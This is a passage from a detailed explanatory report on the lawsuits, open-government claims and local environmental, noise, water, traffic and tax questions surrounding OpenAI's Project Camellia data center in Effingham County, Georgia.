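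Under the old rules, the owner had to submit a site plan for an unlisted use to the planning board and the commission, so the decision was not left to the county manager. If commissioners found the use similar to a listed one, they could permit it by right. If they didn't, the planning board would make a recommendation and the commission could attach conditions. OpenAI would have argued that a data center is a warehouse for computers, and opponents would have replied that no warehouse uses 3.2 gigawatts. Elected officials who could vote no would have heard those arguments in the kind of public review the residents say they missed.

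The March draft handled unlisted uses inconsistently. One passage prohibited any use missing from the table unless the county amended its code, while another kept the procedure for determining that a use is similar to a listed one. If the commission adopted the draft as written, a judge may have to decide which passage controls.

### If the ordinance falls

When a court voids a zoning amendment, the earlier text still applies. Accounts of the ordinance differ on what that text allowed.

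If Callanan is right, the earlier table still permits data centers, so a win for the residents would not change OpenAI's zoning. To change it, they would have to challenge the earlier versions of the table too. The staff reports for July and December 2025 and March 2026 list the officials who reviewed each change but don't mention a planning board hearing. The reports are short, though, and may have left one out.

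The larger obstacle is the 30-day deadline, which passed long ago for every version before August. The residents could argue that an ordinance adopted without a hearing was never law, so the 30 days never started. A judge may hesitate to accept this because it would leave years of zoning changes open to challenge, including changes that other landowners have relied on. But unless the judge accepted this argument or a similar one, the declaration Lee describes, that the unconditional zoning for data centers is invalid, would not cover the earlier tables.

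If the residents are right that the ordinance first allowed data centers on this land, voiding it would mean that data centers are no longer a listed use there. OpenAI would then need commissioners either to find Project Camellia similar to a listed use, if that procedure still exists, or to amend the code again after proper notice and a hearing. The commission is considering making future data centers a conditional use, so a new vote might not produce the same rule.

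A ruling that struck down too much of the county's zoning could also hurt the residents. In *Davidson Mineral Properties v. Monroe County* (1987), a quarry case, the Georgia Supreme Court held that when a county's zoning ordinance is invalid, the land has no valid zoning restriction and the owner may use it as it likes. The court applied the same idea in *Tilley Properties v. Bartow County* (1991), where a company wanted to build a landfill and the county had not complied with the Zoning Procedures Law. The residents therefore need an argument that invalidates the data center entry in the 2025 tables but not the rest of Effingham's industrial zoning. Without that zoning, OpenAI would have fewer limits on what it could build than it has now.

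## Whether the development authority broke open-government law

The environmental group One Hundred Miles sued the development authority on 21 September 2026 with the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm. The suit challenges the authority's deal with OpenAI and is separate from the zoning suit over a vote by elected commissioners. The group accuses the authority of breaking Georgia's open-meetings and public-records laws. It wants a judge to void key parts of the deal, Lee reported, and in late October it asked for that ruling without a trial.

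The group's best argument is about the land sale. A Georgia public body can privately discuss selling land, but a private vote to sell isn't binding until the body votes again in public with the terms disclosed. The price OpenAI paid became public only in November. The more common complaint, that hardly anyone knew about the authority's vote on 21 July, is legally weaker than it sounds.

The plaintiffs estimate that OpenAI's property tax discount, which depends on that vote, could be worth nearly $900 million, according to SEJ's *Georgia Residents Sue Over OpenAI Data Center* (2026), which quotes a report by Inside Climate News. The authority's own figures support this estimate. Its chief executive, Brandt Herndon, expects OpenAI to pay about $870 million in tax over 15 years, The Current reported. With a 50 percent discount, OpenAI would save about the same amount.

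### What has to happen in public

Georgia's Open Meetings Act applies to state agencies, counties, cities and local authorities. It defines a meeting as a gathering of a quorum (the minimum number of members needed to act for the body) to discuss or vote on public business. The body must give notice and post an agenda before a meeting, let the public in, and vote in the open. Within two business days of the meeting, it must make available a list of the subjects it acted on and the members who attended.

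Members must vote in public before closing part of a meeting, and the minutes must record the reason and who voted to close it. The person who chairs the closed part, called an executive session, must then swear in a notarized statement that the discussion stayed within an exception in the law, and must name the exception.

| Subject | Can members discuss it in private? | What must be public |
|---|---|---|
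| Buying, selling or leasing property | Yes | A vote, after someone discloses the property and the terms |
| A lawyer's advice on an actual or possible lawsuit | Yes | A vote on any settlement, after someone discloses the parties and main terms |
| A record the agency may lawfully withhold | Yes, if they can't reasonably discuss it without revealing it | Any vote |
| Recruiting an employer | No separate exception | The discussion and any vote |
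| A property tax discount | No separate exception | The discussion and any vote |

Unlike some other states, Georgia has no exception that lets public bodies close meetings to recruit companies. Kentucky lets public bodies meet privately about a company's proposal if openness would jeopardize the company's choice of site. But in *25 OMD 117* (2025), the Kentucky Attorney General found that Oldham County's governing body broke the law by discussing a proposed data center in a closed session, because the public already knew the location. The Effingham authority might have done better under Kentucky's rule, since residents didn't know the location of OpenAI's project until 22 July. In Georgia, it has to justify its closed discussions under an exception written for another purpose.

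The property exception is the obvious one for the authority to invoke. The tax discount requires the authority to hold legal title to the site while OpenAI keeps control, so the authority could argue that talks about the discount were really talks about buying and leasing property. That argument is plausible, but the authority would then have to meet the exception's conditions, including disclosing the terms before a public vote.

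### The notice for 21 July

The authority brought its July meeting forward from Thursday to Tuesday 21 July. It gave three business days' notice by email and posted a notice on its building, but not on its website.

The Current reported that Georgia requires seven days' notice of regular meetings and a posting on the agency's website. But for meetings outside the regular schedule, the Act generally requires at least 24 hours' notice to the newspaper that carries the county's legal notices. If that paper comes out fewer than four times a week, the public body can instead post a notice at its usual meeting place for 24 hours and alert any local news outlet that has asked in writing. The Effingham Herald is a weekly, and its editor was on the email list.

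The authority therefore probably gave enough notice, if 21 July counts as a special meeting. The law's wording favors the authority, because the 24-hour rule covers any meeting other than a regularly scheduled one for which the body has already given notice. One Hundred Miles could reply that the board merely moved its regular meeting, and could fairly argue from the law's purpose that a public body shouldn't be able to reduce a week's notice to a day's by changing the date.

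Moving the meeting still made a practical difference, because the Herald could have carried the news in an issue published the day before a vote on the usual Thursday.

The residents have a stronger argument about the agenda. The Act requires an agenda to list all matters the body expects to take up, and the authority listed a vote on "Project Gateway". The authority can argue that it listed the item, that the law doesn't specify how much detail to give, and that anyone could have come to find out more. Gateway is also part of the industrial park's name. But a resident could not have learned from the agenda that the vote concerned a data center, OpenAI or a tax discount.

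OpenAI had released Herndon from his nondisclosure agreement about three days before the authority sent out the agenda, so confidentiality may not explain the codename either.

Georgia's courts tend to read the Act broadly, which helps the group. In *Cardinale v. City of Atlanta* (2012), a journalist sued because the minutes of a city council retreat did not show how members had voted. The Georgia Supreme Court rejected the city's argument that the law required names only for a roll-call vote, and held that the minutes had to name members who voted against a proposal or abstained. A judge who takes the same approach to agendas could find that using a codename defeats the purpose of an agenda. However, *Cardinale* did not concern a codename, and ruling against this one would cast doubt on a common practice among agencies that recruit companies.

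### Nine months of private talks

Most of the long secret negotiation was probably legal, though it is what many residents object to most. Herndon is the authority's chief executive, not a member of its board, so his video calls with OpenAI do not count as meetings under the Act. Emails among board members do not count as meetings either, though they are public records.

The Current GA reported that county commissioner Roger Burdette partly blamed the silence on the lack of a written proposal. That would not excuse a closed meeting, because the Act applies whenever a quorum discusses public business, even if nothing is in writing. The county commission, however, is not a defendant in this suit.

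Before July, the authority's board must have approved the nondisclosure agreement and decided how large a tax discount to offer, or let Herndon make those decisions. According to The Current, the authority and county manager Tim Callanan worked through "spreadsheet upon spreadsheet" before settling on the formula. If the board discussed the terms in executive sessions, it should have voted publicly to close those meetings, and there should be sworn statements naming an exception. Missing paperwork would be good evidence for the plaintiffs. If Herndon consulted members one at a time, the plaintiffs would have a harder case, because no quorum gathered.

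The spring trip to OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, could count as a meeting under the Act if a quorum of the authority's board went and discussed the project together. A photo caption in the Effingham Herald suggests that the board has seven members, which would normally make four a quorum. Reports say that members of the authority went but not how many. The Act lets a quorum inspect facilities under its own jurisdiction, but the Texas campus is not under Effingham's. Even if the trip broke the law, a judge could void only decisions the members made there.

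The zoning suit's allegation about an improperly announced executive session probably doesn't help One Hundred Miles. If the three residents mean a session of the commission, a violation would not by itself invalidate anything the development authority did.

### Did the authority ever approve the land sale in public?

The Open Meetings Act allowed the authority's board to discuss the sale to OpenAI's affiliate, Octans GA LLC, in executive session and to vote on a contract there, as long as the board then voted in public on the disclosed terms.

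The press has described one public vote, on 21 July, when the board approved the memorandum of understanding and the tax discount. If the board also approved the land sale that evening, it should have disclosed the price first. Reporters reviewed meeting minutes during the summer, but the price, $773.6 million, became public only in November, so it is unlikely that anyone read out the full terms in July. This evidence isn't conclusive, because minutes can omit what people said and the only outsiders in the room worked for OpenAI.

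The authority's best answer is that its board did not need to vote on the sale. The 2016 agreement lets the park's private developer sign contracts in the authority's name. The authority could argue that an earlier board made the public decision in 2016 and that the developer has been carrying it out since. Companies such as DHL have already moved into the park, according to the Effingham Herald. A ruling that every sale needs its own public vote could raise questions about how those companies got their land.

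One Hundred Miles could reply that a public body can't avoid the disclosure rule by hiring someone else to sell its land. Georgia courts have rejected similar attempts to put public business beyond the open-government laws. In *Northwest Georgia Health System v. Times-Journal* (1995), the Court of Appeals held that private nonprofit companies running public hospital assets had to follow both laws. In *Smith v. Northside Hospital* (2017), however, the Georgia Supreme Court held that a private company operating a public authority's hospital had to disclose only records related to its work on the authority's behalf.

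Selling the authority's own land in its name easily meets that test. But these cases gave people access to records and meetings, and none of them undid a sale to another company.

The Act's wording also creates a difficulty for the plaintiffs. Under its rule about land, a vote in executive session is not binding until a public vote follows. If the board never voted on the sale, in private or in public, the judge has no vote to set aside. The plaintiffs would then have to argue that the sale was itself an official action that the authority could take only in an open meeting, or that the developer had no power to complete it alone. This is probably the hardest legal question in the case, and the answer could depend on the wording of the 2016 agreement and on who signed the deed.

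### Which records the authority could withhold

Under Georgia's Open Records Act, a public record is open unless a law or a court order exempts it. An agency has three business days to produce what it can and to say when the rest will be ready. The agency doesn't have to create records that don't exist, so officials who avoided putting details of the OpenAI talks in writing did not break this law by doing so.

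Because a nondisclosure agreement is neither a law nor a court order, the authority needs a legal exemption to withhold a record that someone requests. It can still honor the agreement by declining to talk about a project.

The land-deal exemption for records is narrower than the one for meetings. It covers appraisals and other records about *acquiring* property, until the purchase is complete or abandoned. The authority was selling, so on a plain reading this exemption does not apply to records of OpenAI's purchase. Companies can protect trade secrets if they identify them in a sworn statement. OpenAI might be able to protect details of its equipment this way, but would have more difficulty protecting the price of public land.

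Georgia has a records exemption for recruiting employers. It covers projects in which a business would spend more than $25 million or hire more than 50 people, so Project Camellia is easily large enough. It is less clear whether a county authority can use the exemption. Lawmakers wrote it for the state Department of Economic Development, and that wording would leave out local bodies. However, the authority could cite a 2016 bill intended to protect other agencies' recruiting records as well.

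The residents could cite *Central Atlanta Progress v. Baker* (2006), in which civic groups refused to release bids they had helped prepare to bring the Super Bowl and the NASCAR Hall of Fame to Atlanta. The Court of Appeals held that the bids were public records, even though private groups held them and other cities were competing. The authority could cite *Deal v. Coleman* (2013), which began with requests for state records about hiring at Kia's car plant in Georgia. During the dispute, lawmakers exempted records of the state's job-training program for new employers, and the Georgia Supreme Court applied the exemption to the earlier requests. The courts will enforce a recruiting exemption that lawmakers have written, but they are unlikely to create one themselves just because secrecy would be useful.

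The recruiting exemption ends once the project has a binding commitment. If the memorandum of 21 July was a binding commitment, the authority could not use the exemption to refuse requests after that date, even if the exemption covers local bodies.

The evidence that the authority delayed releasing records is mixed. On 8 August, The Current was still waiting for answers to some of its records requests, but these are evidence of delay by the authority only if it was the agency that received them. The authority did release its spreadsheets of expected tax revenue when the outlet asked.

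A records violation would also do less for the plaintiffs than a meetings violation. A judge can order an agency to release documents, pay the other side's legal fees if it had no good reason to refuse, and pay a fine. But under the Open Records Act, an agency's delay in releasing a contract does not void it. The records claim may matter most as a way to get evidence for the meetings claim, including documents held by the private developer.

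### Deadlines and the power to void a deal

Anyone challenging an official action under the Open Meetings Act normally has 90 days to sue. One Hundred Miles filed 62 days after the July vote, so that part of its case is on time.

The deadline for challenging earlier decisions depends on whether the board met lawfully. If it did not, the 90 days start when the plaintiff knew or should have known about the violation, as long as that date is within six months of the decision. Suppose the board secretly approved the land agreement in March, when the agreement reportedly moved forward. If the group had no reason to know before OpenAI's announcement on 22 July, it had until 20 October to sue. The authority could say that the April rumors should have prompted the group to look sooner, but public denials by its own chief executive would make that harder to argue.

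The 2016 agreement with the developer is far too old to challenge under open-government law, so the plaintiffs can dispute what it allowed the developer to do but not how the board adopted it. The deadline for such challenges also gives the warehouse companies some protection if a judge rules that later sales needed a public vote.

The Act's main provision for voiding decisions makes an official action nonbinding if the body took it at a meeting "not open to the public as required by this chapter". The authority can argue that the July meeting was open because anyone could have attended. The plaintiffs can respond that the Act also requires "due notice" and a proper agenda before a vote, so public access alone isn't enough. The plaintiffs' reading fits the whole law better, but a judge might hesitate to cancel a $20 billion deal over a vague agenda. A judge would have a stronger reason to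 cancel the sale if it never received a required public vote.

Another obstacle is that Octans now owns the land, but press accounts name only the authority as a defendant. Georgia courts generally want everyone who signed a deed to be a party to the case before they cancel it, because otherwise they would be taking property from someone who had no chance to object. The judge could order the plaintiffs to add Octans, but that would be risky for them because the state constitution's waiver of government immunity strictly limits who else a plaintiff can sue in the same case. They could try to avoid the problem by relying on the Open Meetings Act itself, which lets people and organizations sue to enforce it.

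### The request for a ruling without trial

The plaintiffs' late October motion asks for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the two sides have no real dispute about the facts that matter and the law favors the side asking. The judge has to read the evidence in the way most favorable to the other side. Georgia plaintiffs must wait 30 days after filing a case before they can ask for summary judgment, so One Hundred Miles asked almost as early as it could.

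An early request fits this case better than the November racketeering case. The plaintiffs don't have to prove that anyone lied, intended to do wrong or lowered the value of a house. Much of their evidence should be in documents such as the agenda, the minutes, the sworn statements for any executive session, the 2016 agreement and the deed. If those documents show that the authority needed a public vote on the sale and never held one, a trial would add little.

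The authority can defeat the motion by showing that an important fact is in dispute. For example, a board member could swear that someone explained the land sale and its price aloud before the July vote. The judge could not disbelieve that statement at this stage, even if the minutes didn't mention it. The authority could also ask for more time to gather evidence. The judge may decide some claims and leave others for trial, so the plaintiffs could win their claim about the agenda and still have to prove their claim about the land.

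The authority normally has 30 days to respond to such a motion, so a decision before late November was unlikely. If the judge grants any part of it, the authority can appeal immediately. If the judge denies it, the plaintiffs need permission to appeal before a trial.

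## What the campus could mean for nearby schools and homes

No plaintiff in the three lawsuits is asking a court to decide how loud Project Camellia would be or whether its exhaust would reach a playground. Those questions matter most to the people next to the site, and many of the answers depend on equipment OpenAI hasn't chosen yet.

The campus would have to release heat from 3.2 gigawatts of electricity into the air outdoors, close to homes. OpenAI plans to do this with fans instead of evaporating water. That should spare the county's water supply, but fans make noise and use more electricity.

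### How loud it could be

The Belmont Glen neighborhood is next door to the site, according to *Project Camellia Raises Environmental Concerns in Effingham County*, a guest column in the Effingham Herald by Isaiah Scott, an ornithologist who founded a bird preserve in Rincon. Blandford Elementary School is farther away, between just under half a mile and just under a mile from the site, depending on the source.

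An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound energy and seems about twice as loud. According to Scott, a county ordinance limits the campus to 50 decibels at the property line. That is strict for Georgia, where the most common limits are 65 decibels by day and 55 at night, according to a Georgia Tech review of 26 data center ordinances that Laura Taylor, an economist at the university, described to residents in August. Scott's column compares 50 decibels to a normal conversation. Effingham Herald's *AI Data Centers*, which reports Taylor's session, makes that comparison for 65 decibels, so the column overstates how loud 50 is.

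A fixed limit can still allow a large increase in noise in a quiet place. Taylor said Coweta County requires a noise study before construction and lets a data center add no more than five decibels to existing levels. If a back yard near Rincon measures 35 decibels at night, Coweta's rule would cap the total at 40, while Effingham's would allow 50, which would sound more than twice as loud as the yard does now. The World Health Organization's 2009 European guidelines recommend an average of no more than 40 decibels outside homes at night, so the campus could meet Effingham's limit and still disturb some people's sleep.

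Noise from the campus would fade with distance, at a rate that depends on how the machines are laid out. Sound from a single small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, while sound from a long row of machines falls by only about 3 until the listener is far enough away for the row to act like a single source. For example, if the nearest fans were 500 feet inside the property line and the level at the line were 50 decibels, the level 500 feet beyond the line would be about 44 decibels for a small source and 47 for a long row.

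| Distance beyond the property line | Single source | Long row of machines |
|---|---|---|
| At the line | 50 decibels | 50 decibels |
| 500 feet | 44 | 47 |
| 1,500 feet | 38 | 44 |
| Half a mile | 34 | 42 |
| One mile | 29 | 39 |

The example leaves out wind, trees and walls. It suggests that if the campus kept to the limit, its noise would be faint at the school, especially indoors, but could be heard constantly at the nearest houses.

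Residents at a county workshop on 29 August also raised low-frequency noise, the deep hum of large fans and transformers, according to The Current's *OpenAI data center sparks intense debate at Effingham County meeting* (2026). Low-frequency sound loses less energy in the air than higher sounds do and passes more easily through walls. The usual A-weighted decibel reading also gives it less weight because human ears are less sensitive to low notes, and subtracts about 26 decibels at 63 hertz. A campus could therefore pass an ordinary noise test while neighbors heard a hum indoors. Taylor said some places are considering other measurements for this reason.

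The project's size makes the limit harder to meet. If Camellia used 32 times as much of the same equipment as a traditional 100-megawatt data center, its total sound output would be about 15 decibels higher. OpenAI would have to offset that increase with quieter machines, more distance or better barriers.

It has offered some of this in the site plan that commissioners approved in November, which extends a 20-foot earth berm and a planted buffer. Commissioner Roger Burdette, who had questioned the noise protections two weeks earlier, said the new plan put him "much more at ease", Van Brimmer reported. A berm works best when it blocks the straight line between a machine and a listener. Twenty feet of earth could do that for equipment on the ground but would do much less for fans on a tall roof. Planting usually has to be dense and around 100 feet deep to reduce noise by even five decibels,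 though it does hide the buildings.

#### What other sites can tell Effingham

Officials' main evidence that the campus will be quiet is their visit to OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas. County manager Tim Callanan recalled that "you didn't have to yell" to be heard there. People generally have to raise their voices at arm's length only when noise reaches about 85 decibels, far above Effingham's limit. His account is therefore reassuring about workers' hearing, but it is weak evidence that neighbors could sleep. A week of sound recordings from the edge of the Abilene campus, including low frequencies, would be much better evidence.

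The engineering firm Jacobs assessed the likely noise from a planned five-building data center with a similar cooling system in its *Preliminary Sound Impact Assessment* (2026). It identified the dry coolers, banks of fans that blow outdoor air past hot liquid, as the main source of noise, and chillers and substation transformers as secondary sources. Its staff also measured existing noise every 400 feet along the boundary of a neighboring housing development, for 15 minutes at a time during the day, evening and night. The readings ranged from 47 to 74 decibels.

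Those numbers are from before any data center existed on the site, so they can't be used to tell how loud one would be. But they show that a single background reading for Camellia's 1,400 acres would be close to useless. A house near State Highway 21 may already have more noise than the county would allow from OpenAI, while one beside the woods may have very little.

Data center noise is also a concern outside Georgia. In *What Research Says About the Public Health Dangers of Noise Pollution*, a draft review about Prince William County, Virginia, Coyle (2025) expects most of the 85 to 90 million square feet of data centers approved or under review there to use air cooling, with blowers and chillers on the roofs. Linn Valley's *Data Center Noise and Infrasound*, a local government's guide for residents, acknowledges that data centers can be noisy but says that several popular claims about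 them go beyond current research. The Georgia Tech panel similarly described the health effects of data center noise, particularly at low frequencies, as an emerging area of research.

Callanan says that before construction, OpenAI must give the county a noise study that sets a baseline for the property and analyzes the actual equipment. Burdette has suggested permanent noise monitors with a public dashboard, and said the county may hire an independent engineering firm. The monitors would help most if they were near the houses and recorded low frequencies as well as the standard reading.

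### Backup power and the air children breathe

Residents worry most about diesel generators, the usual backup for data centers. Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which can aggravate asthma, and operators have to run the engines regularly to test them. Backing up all of Camellia would take more than 1,000 generators of 3 megawatts each, a common size for large units.

Callanan says OpenAI plans to use batteries instead of generators. If so, the complaint about rows of generators near a playground would mostly no longer apply. But the Georgia Tech experts didn't know what backup power Camellia would have. Akanksha Menon, a mechanical engineer on the panel, said batteries are generally better for short outages and may not be practical as the only backup for a site that needs hundreds of megawatts.

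OpenAI has a fair answer to Menon's doubt. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI in Georgia* (2026), the campus will mostly train AI models, and the company can slow or stop that work. Batteries might only need to last long enough to save the work and shut the machines down safely. A campus that served users around the clock would have much more reason to keep running through a long outage. The county could make the promise of no diesel backup binding, either as a condition of its approval, if its code allows that, or in a contract. A large set of generators would normally need a state air permit, so a permit application would show that the plan had changed.

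Large lithium batteries can catch fire, and the fires can give off toxic smoke and be hard to put out. Carrie Weber, who lives in a rural part of the county, asked commissioners whether local crews could handle one. Kenny Lak, a Rincon lawyer, objected to placing batteries over permeable soil because contaminated firefighting water could seep down to an aquifer. Callanan replied that OpenAI had discussed paying for equipment and training, the Effingham Herald reported. Replacing diesel with batteries would swap a small, regular exposure for the risk of a rare accident. That is probably better for the school, provided the batteries are well away from it.

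The Abilene campus also has 10 gas turbines, another source of pollution that could matter here. Simon (2026), in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, published a thermal image from late March of one of them running. Simon reports that Texas regulators let data centers start up such equipment without public notice or an environmental review. OpenAI has announced that it plans to use electricity from Georgia Power in Effingham, so the Texas turbines are a poor guide to Rincon's air unless the company later adds its own. But the campus that officials toured has a different power supply from the one they have described to residents.

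Some of the pollution could come from Plant McIntosh, near Rincon, which Georgia Power wants to expand. Scott's column cites estimates that two new gas units there could emit 5 million tons of greenhouse gases and 63,000 pounds of hazardous air pollutants a year. Only part of that would be attributable to OpenAI, though people living near the plant would face the same pollution whichever data center used the power. Tom Krause, a spokesman for the Georgia Public Service Commission, said in the Effingham Herald's *Friday Public Hearing to Address Data Center Power Plant Expansion* that data centers across Georgia were the reason for the expansion and that it was wrong to tie the plant to any one of them.

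### Water on the site and at the power plants

OpenAI's promise about water is strong and, for the site itself, mostly believable. The campus would circulate the same liquid through a closed loop to carry heat from the chips to outdoor coolers, as a car radiator does. Ordinary cooling towers, by contrast, constantly evaporate water that has to be replaced.

On the county's state review form, a planner answered "no clue" when asked whether there was enough water for the project. About a week later, the county entered a figure of 30,000 gallons a day, according to The Current's *How much water will Effingham's OpenAI data center need?* (2026). That is roughly what 100 households use. Brookings' *AI, data centers, and water* gives 300,000 gallons a day for a typical data center, ten times the county's figure for a campus with a vast power demand.

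But the 30,000 gallons covers only ordinary workplace uses such as toilets, kitchens and cleaning. With 1,000 workers, that is a plausible 30 gallons each. The figure excludes the water for first filling the loops and any the cooling system needs later.

Callanan guessed that the campus might have 25 loops of a million gallons each. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that OpenAI's Abilene facility needed only 8 million gallons. Even 25 million would be manageable if OpenAI took the water gradually, since it equals about six days of the treated river water that Effingham already buys from Savannah, at 4 million gallons a day.

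Hot weather is a bigger uncertainty. Michelle Addington, a retired architecture professor with expertise in cooling, said dry cooling works only while the outdoor air is cooler than the liquid. Menon said such systems may not shed all their heat on a hot summer day. Operators then have to evaporate some water or run chillers that use more electricity. Menon also told residents that cooling could take about 100 times as much water as workplace use, even at a site with mostly dry coolers. Applied to Camellia, that ratio would mean 3 million gallons a day for cooling, but Menon was speaking generally and said she couldn't estimate this project's use without its design.

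OpenAI spokesman Aaron McLear said engineers would design the system for southeast Georgia's summers, but he could not give the highest outdoor temperature it would handle. That limit matters more than whether the system is called "closed loop". Some newer AI servers can be cooled with fairly warm liquid, which makes dry cooling easier in a hot climate. If Camellia's servers can, OpenAI may keep its promise without difficulty.

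The campus can't add to pumping from the Floridan aquifer, the main underground source of drinking water, because the state bars new withdrawals in southern Effingham to keep salt water out. The county is building a plant to treat water from the Savannah River, but expects it to open by 2032, up to four years after OpenAI's first phase. Until then, any extra cooling water would have to come from existing supplies.

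Generating the campus's electricity would use much more water. Most power plants that boil water into steam lose some to evaporation during cooling. Kelly Sanders, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, estimated the amount for The Current by assuming the campus would run at 80 percent of full power, or about 22.4 million megawatt-hours a year. Efficient gas plants in Georgia consume about 198 gallons per megawatt-hour, and the state's plants average about 370. At those rates, the campus's electricity would require roughly 4 billion to 8 billion gallons a year, or 11 million to 22 million a day.

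That is several hundred times the figure on the state form. The water would come from rivers across Georgia, not from Effingham's taps, so OpenAI's local promise could still be true. Dry cooling increases this off-site use because its fans need power.

### Wetlands and flooding

OpenAI needs federal permission to fill 72 acres of wetlands (Landers, 2026, *OpenAI data center would fill 72 acres of wetlands*). That is about 5 percent of the site. According to Scott's column, construction could turn a much larger area of wetlands, roughly 1,000 acres, into hard surface.

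Scott may have combined the wetland loss with the total area to be built on or paved. According to the final report of the state's regional-impact review, buildings, pavement and other hard surfaces would cover about 65 percent of the site, or some 910 acres, and much of that land may not be wetland. The 72-acre figure could also understate the ecological loss, because federal permits have covered only wetlands with a continuous surface connection to larger waters since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Sackett v. EPA*. A survey of all the site's wetlands, protected or not, would resolve the difference.

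A data center expansion at Fort Gillem, near Atlanta, would fill 5.79 acres of wetland for about 850,000 square feet of floor space, according to Georgia EPD, the state's environmental regulator. Camellia would fill 12 times as much wetland in total, and more than twice as much per square foot of floor space.

The US Army Corps of Engineers issues the permit under section 404 of the Clean Water Act. The Corps has to consider whether a practical alternative would do less damage to wetlands and streams, and it normally makes the developer pay to restore or protect wetlands elsewhere. That can make up for lost habitat in the region, but it doesn't replace the flood storage beside a particular neighborhood.

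Flooding is the more immediate concern for homeowners. One inch of rain on 910 acres of hard surface produces nearly 25 million gallons of runoff, about as much as Callanan estimates it would take to fill every cooling loop. Scott says the site drains toward Dasher Creek and Sweigoffer Creek, and that an early plan showed 11 retention ponds. Large enough ponds can hold back the water and release it slowly, and large warehouses would have needed them too.

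The Coastal Regional Commission, which ran the state review, advised the county to study the drainage system and flood zones, according to the Effingham Herald. The review did not find that the project would flood anyone, but the conservation group Savannah Riverkeeper warned that runoff could increase substantially and carry pollutants into nearby waterways. The review also raised concerns about wildlife. Scott describes the site as wet pine flatwoods, a habitat for gopher tortoises and 120 species of birds. OpenAI told him it had used a federal database to check for threatened species, but such a check lists animals that might be present, and confirming whether they are there requires a survey of the site.

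### Traffic and construction

OpenAI is probably right that the campus, once running, would bring less traffic than warehouses. If all 1,000 workers OpenAI hopes for drove alone, they would make about 2,000 trips a day. Callanan says the land could have held 8 million square feet of warehouses. At a typical planning rate of 1.5 trips per 1,000 square feet, those would produce about 12,000 trips a day, many by truck.

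Construction could be much worse. OpenAI has promised thousands of jobs, many of them temporary, and the work may last from early 2027 into the 2030s. If 3,000 builders each drove to and from the site alone, they would make 6,000 trips a day, not counting deliveries of concrete, steel and electrical equipment. Simon reports that clouds of construction dust reached a rancher who lived next to the project in Abilene.

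Blandford Elementary is on McCall Road, so the routes and hours of construction trucks could affect pupils more than the finished campus would. A child who starts kindergarten there in 2027 could finish elementary school before construction ends. Keeping trucks off McCall Road during school drop-off and pickup would cost OpenAI little, and commissioners could ask for it now.

### House prices

The plaintiffs in the November suit cite a few purchase offers, but these aren't enough to separate the effect of a data center from the effects of mortgage rates, local growth or the condition of a particular house.

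A useful study would compare sales near the site with sales of similar houses farther away, before and after the announcement on 22 July. Suppose prices within a mile fell by 2 percent over a year while prices five miles away rose by 3 percent. The project's estimated effect would be a loss of about 5 percent, because prices near the site would probably have risen too without the project. The county's property records could support such a study after a year or so of sales, but the estimate could be very uncertain if few homes sold, especially for a single neighborhood like Belmont Glen.

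Evidence from Northern Virginia, where data centers have spread for decades, may not be a good guide to how the campus would affect home values. High incomes and access to jobs around Washington support prices there, so strong prices near data centers don't prove that data centers are harmless. Rincon has a different housing market, and few places have had a 3.2-gigawatt campus next to them.

Buyers may demand a discount now because they don't know how loud the campus will be, then pay more if it turns out to be quiet. Lower property taxes would generally push up prices across the county, while noise and construction would affect the closest homes. A homeowner in Belmont Glen could therefore lose money even if the average house in Effingham gained value.

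### The civil rights complaint

Five days after the announcement, a Guyton resident asked the federal Environmental Protection Agency to investigate. The 27 July complaint, which the EPA published, names the county commission, the school district responsible for Blandford, and the state and regional planning agencies. It relies on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars recipients of federal money from discriminating by race, color or national origin.

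The complaint says the site sits beside a working-class area where many families moved because they couldn't afford Savannah. It says 51 percent of Blandford's pupils come from low-income households, which would be about 480 children. It objects to fan noise and diesel exhaust near them, and says the campus could have gone on the county's more than 8,500 acres of isolated industrial land, some of it near Plant McIntosh. The resident wants the EPA to investigate, to seek a halt to permits until a full federal environmental study is complete, and to make the county consider other sites.

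The argument about location deserves an answer, but Title VI is a poor way to get one. The complaint describes harm to people with low incomes, whom Title VI doesn't protect as a group, and gives no figures on race or national origin. An executive order of April 2025 also told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent. The complaint also claims that the county spent five years widening roads and laying sewers as cover for the project, which is hard to reconcile with records showing that OpenAI first met the development authority in October 2025.

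Some of its health claims are also overstated, such as the claim that research confirms that low-frequency noise severely impairs children's learning. The best-known studies of noise and learning looked at schools near busy airports, where the noise was much louder than a compliant data center should be half a mile away.

The EPA's rules call for an early decision on whether to accept, reject or refer a complaint. The published document is only the complaint, and its publication doesn't mean the agency has opened an investigation. The wetlands permit may be a better place to argue for another site, since the Corps has to consider alternatives. However, the Corps will focus more on damage to water and wetlands than on noise at a school.

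### What the development plan has to settle

The detailed development plan, and the studies that go with it, should supply the facts that would let residents check OpenAI's promises.

| Effect | What is still missing | Where it should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at the nearest houses | The number, type and height of the fans, and existing noise levels | The noise study |
| Exhaust near the school | The type of backup power, and testing hours for any generators | The development plan, and a state air permit if one is needed |
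| Battery fires | The batteries' location and a way to contain contaminated water | The county's fire and engineering reviews |
| Cooling water | The hottest day the dry coolers can handle, and how much water they need beyond that | The final cooling design and water-service plan |
| Flooding | The size of the ponds and where they drain | The stormwater review |
| Construction traffic | Truck routes and working hours | County permits, if officials require them |

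The baseline noise measurements need to be taken first. Crews were already preparing the site in November, and once heavy machinery is running every day, nobody will be able to measure how quiet the neighborhood was before construction.

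## Who pays for the power and who gains from the taxes

Most people in Effingham County live too far from the site to hear its fans. Supporters of Project Camellia say these residents will have lower power bills, because data centers will pay more than it costs to serve them, and lower property taxes, because OpenAI will be the county's largest taxpayer.

Signed agreements support parts of the claims about power bills and taxes. Georgia Power has promised not to bill households for certain losses if OpenAI leaves early, and OpenAI has accepted a formula for its tax payments. But lower bills and an end to the county's tax on homeowners are forecasts that depend on decisions regulators and local boards have yet to make.

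### The power contract and its approval

The contract is for 3,210 megawatts, according to a cover letter by Haswell (2026), Georgia Power's director of regulatory affairs. The utility filed the contract as a trade secret "in its entirety", so the public knows its terms only from official statements. In its July announcement, Georgia Power (2026) said OpenAI would pay the full cost of the infrastructure and service it needs and would provide financial assurances. The announcement also described a 25-year agreement that lets the utility reduce the campus's power when the grid is under strain.

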